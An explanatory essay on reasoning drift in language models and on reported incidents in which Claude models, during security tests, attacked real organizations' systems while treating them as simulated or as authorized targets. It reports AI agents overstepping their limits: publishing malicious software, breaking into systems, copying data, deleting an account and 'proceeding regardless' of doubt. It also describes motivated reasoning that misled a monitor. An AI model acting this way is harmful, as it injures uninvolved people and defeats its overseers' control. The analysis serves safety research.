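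The researchers first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns was falling. Earlier mistakes don't explain this decline, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

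The longer context might have made the task harder, or the models might have responded to the mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written, and varied its share of wrong answers. When the record contained no mistakes, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect on turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in large and small models alike. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and explain that a model trained to produce likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, the model treats its errors as evidence about what sort of text it is writing, much as the model in the slot machine example treated its own plays as if an expert had made them.

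By contrast, when Qwen3 reasoning models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, as they were trained to do, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step or to check their answers didn't achieve this. Reinforcement learning may have helped, because it rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. But the record also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too. An agent can't ignore its earlier results so easily when its later work depends on them.

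The same study shows how much a chain of thought can help. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest sum each could get right at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, handled over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, its accuracy per step must have been about 99.99 percent.

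### When a correction leaves the mistake in place

Within a single chain of thought, any earlier mistakes remain in the model's context. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try other approaches before they stop. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in each chain with the later ones, using five open models on a set of competition math problems and a set of difficult science questions.

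Jiang and colleagues left out the cases where both the first and later solutions were right. In 80 percent of the remaining cases on the math problems, Qwen3-32B's first and later solutions were all wrong. Its later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13 percent of cases and a wrong answer with a right one in 7 percent, so they corrected about 8 percent of wrong first solutions. Across all the models and both sets of questions, this correction rate ranged from 1 to 8 percent, and later solutions always replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Without the omitted cases, however, we can't calculate how often later solutions replace a right first solution with a wrong one. If most first solutions are right, the chance could be quite small.

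To find out how mistakes spread, Jiang and colleagues had other models identify the errors in each chain and judge whether an earlier error had caused each one. Suppose a model counts 12 possibilities when there are 14, uses 12 to calculate a total, then uses the total to calculate a probability. The miscount is the root of a tree of errors. A chain with several unrelated first mistakes has several trees, which the researchers call a forest of errors.

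On the math problems, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 error trees, with 7.1 errors per tree. Its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees, with 8.4 errors per tree, and each error led to 50 percent more new ones. These averages imply roughly 49 errors in a first solution and 68 in a later one, so the models that labeled the errors must have counted many minor slips. When the researchers corrected an error but not the one that had caused it, more errors followed. Correcting the root error slowed the spread, even after it had led to others.

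Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in the chain. During the first solution, the model corrected the mistake 67 percent of the time. In 32 percent of cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the original mistake. In the example above, it might write that the count should be 14 and then keep using the total calculated from 12. During later solutions, 64 percent of the corrections were fake and the model refused to correct the mistake 31 percent of the time, which leaves about 5 percent for real corrections.

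This suggests stopping the reasoning early. The researchers' method steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution and cuts most of the reasoning that would have followed. It improved performance by up to 19 percent and reduced token use by 38 to 70 percent.

### Why long chains are wrong more often

Comparing the error rates of long and short chains would exaggerate the harm from length, because models write longer chains for harder questions. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of easy questions right with chains of 1,000 tokens, and 40 percent of hard questions right with chains of 8,000 tokens. The long chains are wrong six times as often, even if length has no effect on accuracy.

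Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the amount of reasoning on the same question. Accuracy rose with more reasoning on Sinha and colleagues' sums, since the model can't do a long sum in one step. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the model continued past its first solution. Their comparison is also imperfect, because a model may try more approaches when it is already struggling.

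Whether more reasoning harms accuracy should depend on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose each additional solution replaces 10 percent of right answers with wrong ones and corrects 5 percent of wrong answers. Accuracy then moves towards 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1), or 33 percent. Five more solutions would lower a model's accuracy from 70 percent to about 50 percent, but on questions where it starts at 20 percent, they would raise it to 27 percent.

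### Sound logic about things that aren't there

A model that answers questions about a video has to keep its reasoning consistent with what the video shows, whereas a math problem contains everything the model needs to solve it. *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten sets of video questions, with and without a chain of thought. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, did worse with a chain of thought on eight of the ten, and its average score across all ten fell by 2.4 percentage points. The largest drop, from 51.8 to 44.1 percent, was on a test of whether models invent details.

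Many of the wrong chains contained no logical mistakes. In one video, a hand bends a piece of paper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the paper was already bent and that the hand seemed about to straighten it, then concluded that the video showed someone straightening something. That conclusion would have been reasonable if the description had been correct. Luo and colleagues call this visual thinking drift.

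Luo and colleagues use Bayesian probability to explain this drift. The probability of each new token depends partly on the video and partly on the text so far. As the text gets longer, the model gives more weight to it and less to the video, so an invented detail can influence everything that follows. In predictive processing terms, the model assigns too much precision to its own text and too little to the video. Luo and colleagues also found that a majority vote among 20 chains was considerably more accurate than a single chain, so some invented details must vary between attempts.

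Reasoning didn't hurt every model or every task. The open models did better with a chain of thought on questions that involved counting movements or actions. GPT-4o improved on seven of the ten sets and gained an average of 3.8 points across all ten. Its score on questions about spatial relationships rose from 27.8 to 45.3 percent.

Luo and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refer to what was visible. A larger model listed the details in each training video that were relevant to the question. A response earned an extra reward if its answer was right and another model judged that its chain of thought referred to those details. On average, the trained model scored 4.0 points higher than the original did with a chain of thought, but only about 1.7 points higher than the original did when answering directly. Most of the gain therefore made up for what the original had lost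 by reasoning.

The new model had also received other training, including rewards for correct answers, so a better comparison is with Video-R1, an earlier reasoning model whose training data Luo and colleagues reused. The two models scored within 1.3 points of each other on seven of the ten sets. But Video-R1 was 8.9 and 18.6 points behind on the two tests of invented details, where a reward for accurate description ought to help most.

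### Measuring whether reasoning favors what a model already believes

An invented detail could push a conclusion in any direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studies whether reasoning tends to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned, a tendency the paper calls belief entrenchment.

The test relies on a property of Bayes' rule. A person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so a Bayesian's current belief doesn't predict whether that belief will go up or down on average. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value.

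To test this, the researchers recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model considers four events:

| Event | Belief before reasoning | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| B | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 |
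| D | 80% | 85% | +5 |

The average prior belief is 50 percent and the average change is zero. Multiplying each prior's distance from 50 by its change and adding the results gives (−30 × −10) + (−10 × 5) + (10 × 0) + (30 × 5) = 400. Dividing this by the sum of the squared distances, 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000, gives a slope of 0.2. So a belief that starts 10 points higher tends to gain 2 points more. Over many questions, a Bayesian's slope would be close to zero. A negative slope would mean that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

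He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on three kinds of question. Some were about future events and came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Some came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The rest were about whether a conference would accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The researchers either gave the models no special instructions, told them to think critically, or told them to stick to their initial opinion.

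With a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. The average score for a single reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for the forum. If the same score applied to each of ten steps in a row, a forecast that began 10 points above the neutral level would end about 14 points above it, and an opinion on a forum question that began at the same point would end about 27 points above it. Instructions to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instructions to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, the score was no longer distinguishable from zero, but debates about research papers often produced higher scores than a chain of thought.

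He and colleagues found that combinations with higher Martingale Scores tended to make less accurate forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those near 0.04 did worse. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for a positive slope, in which a model begins with a cautious answer and, after some reasoning, states what it had good grounds to believe all along. Its beliefs would then move predictably away from 50 percent, but its forecasts should improve. The finding is a correlation across combinations, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish the same link for research papers.

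The beliefs are estimates, and they cover only what the model states in its reasoning. GPT-4o read each step and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly that step supported the claim. Its ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72, although each person rated at most 20 problems. Random errors in the ratings wouldn't produce a false positive, because if GPT-4o rates a prior belief too high by chance, the change that follows looks too small, which makes the slope more negative. A consistent bias is more of a concern. If GPT-4o mistakes longer arguments for more confident ones, it would rate beliefs as moving away from the middle even if the model's confidence hadn't changed.

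### Wrong answers that a model is sure of

A model can give a false answer with high confidence even without a long chain of thought. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave open models two sets of factual questions and called a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it was above its average confidence in its correct answers.

The share of mistakes that counted as high-confidence depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B got 29 percent of the questions in one set wrong, and 26 percent of these mistakes were high-confidence based on the probability of the tokens in its answers. The figure was 20 percent when the researchers measured how often the model repeated the same answer, and between 62 and 69 percent when they asked the model how sure it was. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, got only 17 percent of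 the questions wrong, but it repeated the same answers so consistently that 53 percent of its mistakes counted as high-confidence by that measure. Checking whether its answers agreed would therefore have been a poor way to catch these mistakes.

High-confidence mistakes were harder to remove than others. Models were more likely to keep them when Xu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider their answers. After fine-tuning to say "I don't know" in place of wrong answers, models still gave a larger share of their high-confidence mistakes than of their other mistakes. This is partly a matter of definition, because an answer that a model gives repeatedly is bound to be hard to change.

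Giving the models relevant evidence reduced their mistakes. With 20 relevant passages to read, Llama 3.1 8B made 65 percent fewer high-confidence mistakes and 68 percent fewer other mistakes. Mistral 7B's high-confidence mistakes fell by more than its other mistakes. In this respect, the mistakes differ from clinical delusions, which people keep despite strong evidence. But the models saw the passages before answering, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to the same evidence after giving an answer.

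Xu and colleagues traced some of the misplaced confidence to training. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented entities and found that, for each high-confidence mistake, the training data contained an average of 27 examples with a similar question and the same wrong answer. After they removed the similar examples, high-confidence mistakes fell from 0.7 to 0.1 percent of all answers. When they mixed false answers into the training data, the models made more high-confidence mistakes if those answers agreed with one another than if they varied.

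### What has changed in newer models

None of these experiments on drift included the leading models of late 2026, and their results suggest that some of the effects depend on the model. Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's reasoning mode, and GPT-4o usually benefited from reasoning about videos. But the forest of errors appeared in reasoning models, including Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a positive Martingale Score in all nine of its chain-of-thought tests, although He and colleagues haven't studied reasoning models systematically.

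METR's recent work suggests where newer models are still weak. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, which it can't do for a philosophical argument.

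Time horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with time horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Drift may account for some of that difference, but so could unclear instructions or missing background knowledge. A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood its situation or lacked the skill to finish the job.

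## What happened when AI agents took the real internet for a simulation?

The transcript of an agent's run contains both the evidence the agent received and what it wrote about that evidence, which a success rate can't show. In July 2026 Anthropic searched transcripts of its security tests and found that its Claude models had attacked real organizations while treating the organizations' systems as parts of an exercise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the models' reasoning much more closely.

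The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The other three models also broke into third parties' systems, and one copied users' data and deleted an account.

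| Model | Runs | How it described the systems it attacked | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | A replica of the internet, with other competitors' targets | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most, the target stopped responding |
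| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

The models had a good reason at first to believe they were in a simulation, because Anthropic had told them something false. Mythos 5 did start in a simulated environment, but it reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and continued to regard its surroundings as simulated. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced a relative, though nobody has told them so. Comparing the models' belief to a delusion is therefore a poor way to explain how it began, but more useful for asking why it lasted.

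It is also easy to see where the models got the idea of a simulation. Experience doesn't teach people that impostors replace their mothers, as Matthew Parrott pointed out, but many of Claude's training environments contain mock websites and applications. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation when unsure. This resembles Harding and colleagues' proposal that people with delusions apply a learned first guess in the wrong setting. However, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training, and Mythos 5 had hours to correct a first guess.

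### Mythos 5 and the elaborate simulation

Mythos 5 did consider that the internet might be real. At action 81, it met a check designed to block automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." In the next step, it reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack. According to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model called this "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." The thought was sensible, but Mythos 5 concluded from it that the internet was fake, when it could also have concluded that it had picked the wrong solution.

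It gave two main reasons. It didn't recognize the organizations that had certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine, and the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. Gemini had made the same mistake about the date.

After that, Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence as part of the simulation. When it found a number of real internet domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When security companies' automated scanners installed its software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic notes that the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

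Gershman's account of side hypotheses is the explanation of delusion that most closely matches this case. Mythos 5 could explain realistic details by supposing the simulation was elaborate, just as the man who suspected his coworkers could explain their innocent behavior by supposing they were careful plotters.

The comparison is loose because the man updates correctly. Each innocent act makes him think a plot is slightly less likely, whereas Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of a real system as further evidence of a simulated one. Like Gemini, it seems to have compared only an elaborate simulation with a crude one, leaving out the possibility that what it saw was real.

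### Reading the same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was able to recognize the evidence at all. It took the output of each tool call in the run and showed it, without anything that came before, to a separate instance of the same model. These fresh instances judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly read its evidence that way only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It described 72 percent of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent. (Three cases are 1 percent of about 300, not of 1,881, so these percentages probably cover only some of the run's actions.)

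The result shows that the model could tell what a real system looked like, which rules out simple ignorance. Something in its context changed how it read the same text. This closely resembles the bias against disconfirmatory evidence in people with delusions, though naming the bias doesn't explain it in either case.

But bias can't explain the whole gap between 79 and 1 percent. The fresh instances hadn't read that there was no internet access, and a reasoner who has read this should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and that a typical output is four times as probable from a real system. After one such output, the odds are still about 25 to 1, so a careful reasoner would still think the system was simulated. After four independent outputs, the odds are 99 to 256, and the system is probably real. The prompt could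 justify Mythos 5's readings for a short while, but the model took more than 1,800 further actions.

The agent's best defense would be that the outputs weren't independent, since a single elaborate simulation would explain all of them. Whether this works depends on how probable such a simulation was to begin with. If one practice environment in four were that elaborate, seeing a convincing internet would again lower the odds of a simulation only from 99:1 to about 25:1. If one in a thousand were, the odds would fall to 99:1,000, or about a 9 percent chance.

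It's debatable which figure is closer to the truth. As Anthropic pointed out in July, practice environments commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target alone shouldn't make a model suspect that it's on the real internet. But here the designers would have had to imitate email providers, payment companies, a software registry and the security firms that monitor it. One in four seems far too high. If Mythos 5 was reasoning about probabilities at all, its mistake may have been to assign too high a prior probability to elaborate simulations, which training on mock websites could have encouraged.

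### How acknowledged doubt faded

To see how Mythos 5's interpretation of the evidence changed over time, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points, asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, and counted how often it acknowledged that they might. These questions did not interrupt the original run.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
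| Shortly after deciding to publish the software, at about action 70 | Peak of about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | Around 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to the first compaction, at about action 870 | Between 5% and 25% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the software | Near zero |
| Just after the second compaction, at about action 1,690 | About 40% |
| The rest of the run | Around 30% |

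At action 81, close to the peak, Mythos 5 gave only a 5 percent probability that its target was real, and it lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway. So the peak doesn't mean that it was 88 percent sure it was on the real internet, and the high early figures may mostly reflect a willingness to mention a small risk. The later decline is still striking, because most of the evidence that arrived in the meantime pointed towards a real system.

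Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as simulated, and these descriptions accumulated in its context. If it treated them as statements from an informed source, its confidence should have grown without new evidence from the world, as Ortega and colleagues' theory of self-delusion predicts. A predictive-processing theorist might say instead that the belief became overly precise as it consolidated, as Diaconescu and colleagues suggest happens with delusions. Anthropic's explanation is simpler. It found that the model had a bias towards continuing down a path once it had chosen it, and that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 much less often after even a few turns of its own activity.

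These explanations all predict a decline, so the curve can't be used to tell which is right. They predict different results if someone removed the model's earlier statements and left the evidence in place. Nobody ran that experiment on this transcript, but compaction is similar, since it replaces the text in the context without changing the outside world.

The model's remaining acknowledgment of possible harm almost vanished after the first compaction, but after the second, acknowledgment jumped from near zero to about 40 percent. If compaction mainly cleared away the model's repeated assertions, doubt should have returned both times, and if it mainly turned a conclusion into a recorded fact, doubt should have fallen both times. The effect must therefore have depended on what each summary kept, or on chance. Anthropic notes the changes without explaining them, but it has published the transcript,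 so other researchers can compare the summaries.

Delusions have no real counterpart to this. Corlett and colleagues' idea that each reminder stores a delusion again, more strongly, might describe the first compaction, but it makes the second harder to understand. A patient's conviction doesn't normally depend on which notes someone kept from the previous day, but Mythos 5's stated belief apparently did. This suggests that much of the belief was in the text rather than in any lasting change to the model.

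### The sealed replica

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, took the question more seriously. It worked on its intended target until the test environment automatically shut that target down after 24 hours. The model reached the public internet while looking for the target, then spent roughly 50,000 tokens considering and testing whether what it had found was real.

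The evidence was mixed. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine, publicly known one. But a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply took only 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection by that route. It eventually proposed that the whole test was running inside a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet.

Fresh instances judged that 66 percent of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had judged that 31 percent pointed to the real internet, 38 percent pointed to a simulation and 24 percent was ambiguous, and it had taken no position on the rest. The bias looks milder than Mythos 5's, partly because Anthropic measured the research model while it was openly debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly ever did.

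When Anthropic replayed the period of deliberation, the model wrongly concluded in 75 percent of replays that it was in a simulation. Harding and colleagues' comparison with a walker who gets stuck in a pit on a dark hillside fits this quite well. Most replays led to the same false belief, and once the model held it, new information seemed to confirm it. For example, the model took neighboring systems for other competitors' targets. Whenever Anthropic asked whether its own targets were real third-party systems, it answered that they weren't, apart from a few moments of renewed doubt.

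The order of events also resembles the way a delusion can follow delusional mood. The research model's target had vanished, and the model then explained its surroundings as a replica. There is no evidence that this explanation brought the kind of relief that may reinforce a delusion, but it did let the model carry on with its task. In later tests, when Anthropic offered the model a legitimate way to abandon the task, it often took it.

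The comparison with delusion is weakest on insight. After the model had deliberated, Anthropic asked it whether its treatment of the evidence had been biased. The model conceded this at least partly in every answer and fully in 60 percent, and in 28 percent it went on to conclude that the environment was real. Established delusions don't usually give way to one question. But the question was leading, because the questioner had already told the model that it was accepting evidence for a simulation and explaining away evidence against it. In some answers, the model may merely have been agreeing.

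More than 600 actions after its deliberation, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack. The real name mattered, but it was seldom enough to make the model stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from this point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays, and in none of the replays where Anthropic had replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

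The model might still have stopped eventually, even though it rarely did so within ten actions. If each further set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If it tended to make the same decision every time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

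### A real target and an assumed permission

Claude Opus 4.7 did not theorize that the internet was simulated. After taking about 1,800 actions without getting the hidden data from the fictional company it was meant to target, it discovered a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote that this was a real website with real users. When asked at various points during the attack, it agreed 89 percent of the time that the company was real.

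The model's false belief was that it had permission to access the system. In 75 percent of answers it said it was authorized, reasoning that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the names matched. When Anthropic asked it to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to the correct explanation, a real company with no connection to the exercise.

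Opus 4.7 gave the truth a one in four chance when someone listed it as an option, but it almost never raised the possibility itself. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5 percent of the time. As Parrott also points out, Bayes' rule can't correct a reasoner who never considers the true hypothesis.

This is better described as an unchecked assumption than a delusion, though. Little of what Opus 4.7 saw bore directly on permission, so it wasn't holding out against a stream of contrary evidence. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. People make the same mistake when they walk through an unlocked door and assume they are allowed in.

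The early version of Opus 4.6 falls somewhere in between. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but another configuration error prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated, yet it treated the machines it was attacking as exercise equipment in 87 percent of its reasoning passages. It considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1 percent. In one passage it suggested they might be "random cloud instances", which was about right, but it didn't pursue the thought. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three.

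These last two cases show that the next step could look like part of the task without a strange belief. "This company must have agreed to take part" had the same effect as "this is a replica of the internet." A monitor that searched only for talk of simulations would have missed both Opus models.

### Anthropic's first account and its revision

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its test). In its July account, it wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, which it described as the behavior it most wanted to see.

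The company had drawn these conclusions largely from what the models wrote. By September, after replaying the runs and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic had changed its mind. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", it wrote, blaming the haste of its first analysis. It now described the problem as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because in most replays the model did not stop.

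The first account's mistake is easy to make because Mythos 5's chain of thought is coherent, and someone who reads it from the beginning will find an explanation for nearly everything that happens. Anthropic found that this reasoning also convinced one of its own automated monitors. Evidence against the model's story came from checks that didn't depend on it, such as showing the outputs to fresh instances or replaying the run.

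There were only seven runs, and four of those were attempts at the same exercise with the same mistake. The percentages come from many outputs, questions and replays, but most of them describe what could have happened within a single transcript, not how often a model would form such a belief in a new setting. Anthropic also relied heavily on other language models to classify the answers, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any one rate. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe, which suggests that behavior this serious was rare in its own records.

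METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from that investigation. It is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, so it can't confirm the figures from the transcripts.

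The best outside evidence comes from a July 2026 security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so the configuration error behind the earlier incidents can't be the whole explanation.

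In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

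## Were the models mistaken, or were they rationalising?

What Mythos 5 said in the recreated AISI test doesn't fit well with a sincere belief that its targets were simulated. But that belief appears repeatedly in the chains of thought from the July incidents, which can be understood in at least four ways.

On the most charitable reading, Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Its instructions and training gave it good reason to expect a simulation, and it then put too little weight on the evidence against one. If so, clear enough evidence should have stopped it.

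Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have believed that a system was simulated because it wanted to finish its task. Deciding this always allowed it to carry on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published before the full assessment, calls this motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, define the term as working towards a desired outcome, for example by emphasizing the reasons for it and downplaying the reasons against it. They point out that a chain of thought could record such reasoning faithfully and still mislead a reader.

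The model's written reasoning may also not reflect what guided its actions. After hundreds of steps towards an attack, the most likely next step is another step towards it, and the model may have written an explanation to go with that step. The explanation could then change without any change in behavior.

The most radical view is that "belief" is the wrong word for a language model. Mythos 5's answers varied with the wording of the question and changed abruptly after compaction. If no single state underlies these answers, it makes no sense to ask which was sincere.

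### When the evidence became clearer

Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript at two points: action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers added technical details, such as security certificates, that made the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

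At action 67, the model wrote in about 11 percent of continuations that its target might be real. The real-looking details raised that share to 88 percent, and the fake-looking details lowered it almost to zero. But the model's actions hardly changed. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of continuations from action 67 and in 74 to 89 percent from action 58, whichever details it saw. In one continuation it wrote that it might have reached the real software index and that it was "proceeding regardless."

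This evidence that the text didn't report what guided the actions may be weaker than it looks, because a model can write that a target might be real without thinking that it probably is. If the certificates raised the model's estimate of the probability that the target was real from 2 to 10 percent, it might mention the possibility much more often while still thinking that a simulation was far more likely. Its answers to a direct question fit this interpretation. With the real-looking details, only 17 percent of its answers were that its actions would or might affect real systems, compared with 10 percent without them, and the difference could be due to chance.

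The experiment is therefore consistent with an honest mistake, but only if the model was also reckless. With a 10 percent chance that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile only if the harm of a real attack is less than nine times the benefit of finishing the exercise (0.9 / 0.1). Few people would consider the harm of breaking into strangers' computers that small compared with the benefit of finishing an exercise.

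Anthropic then added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model would have carried on if it were indifferent to real harm, or if its actions didn't depend on what it read about its surroundings. The result therefore favors the readings on which Mythos 5 believed in the simulation, whether honestly or conveniently, since even a convenient belief is hard to keep once the evidence clearly contradicts it. The line may also have worked as a warning, because tool output doesn't usually specify that a host isn't a replica, and the model may have inferred that somebody wanted it to stop.

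Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it appeared to have permission. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of continuations from the unedited transcript, and in 67 percent after the researchers added a record showing that the company had been in business for years. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The word "belief" is useful here because someone who supposed that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission could have predicted which of these edits would change its behavior.

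### Habit, pressure and a way out

An experiment on the internal research model shows that the text in a model's chain of thought can control what it does. Anthropic returned to the moment when this model had recognized a real company, and wrote the opening of its next chain of thought. When the opening stated that the situation was real, the model backed off within ten actions every time. It backed off 14 percent of the time after a neutral opening, and never after one stating that the internet was simulated. So a flat statement that the situation is real can stop an attack, whereas Mythos 5's remarks that its target might be real did not. However, these are different models, and a sentence that a researcher inserts may have more influence than one the model writes unprompted.

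Another experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55 percent after one further turn of its own activity, and 40 percent after three. The instruction was still in its context and still in force. It applied whether or not the internet was real, so nothing the model had learned about the internet could have canceled it.

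The model may have been pursuing its task, or it may have had a habit of continuing whatever it was doing. A test on the research model helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. The model took this option every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. A model continuing only out of habit should have ignored the offer. When the researchers instead replayed the later period in which the model debated whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

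In replays where all the evidence clearly pointed to the real internet, the research model interpreted that evidence correctly and never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic thinks this drive to find a target, combined with the lack of any way to quit, would make the model likely to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

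In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the others it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. It never caused severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

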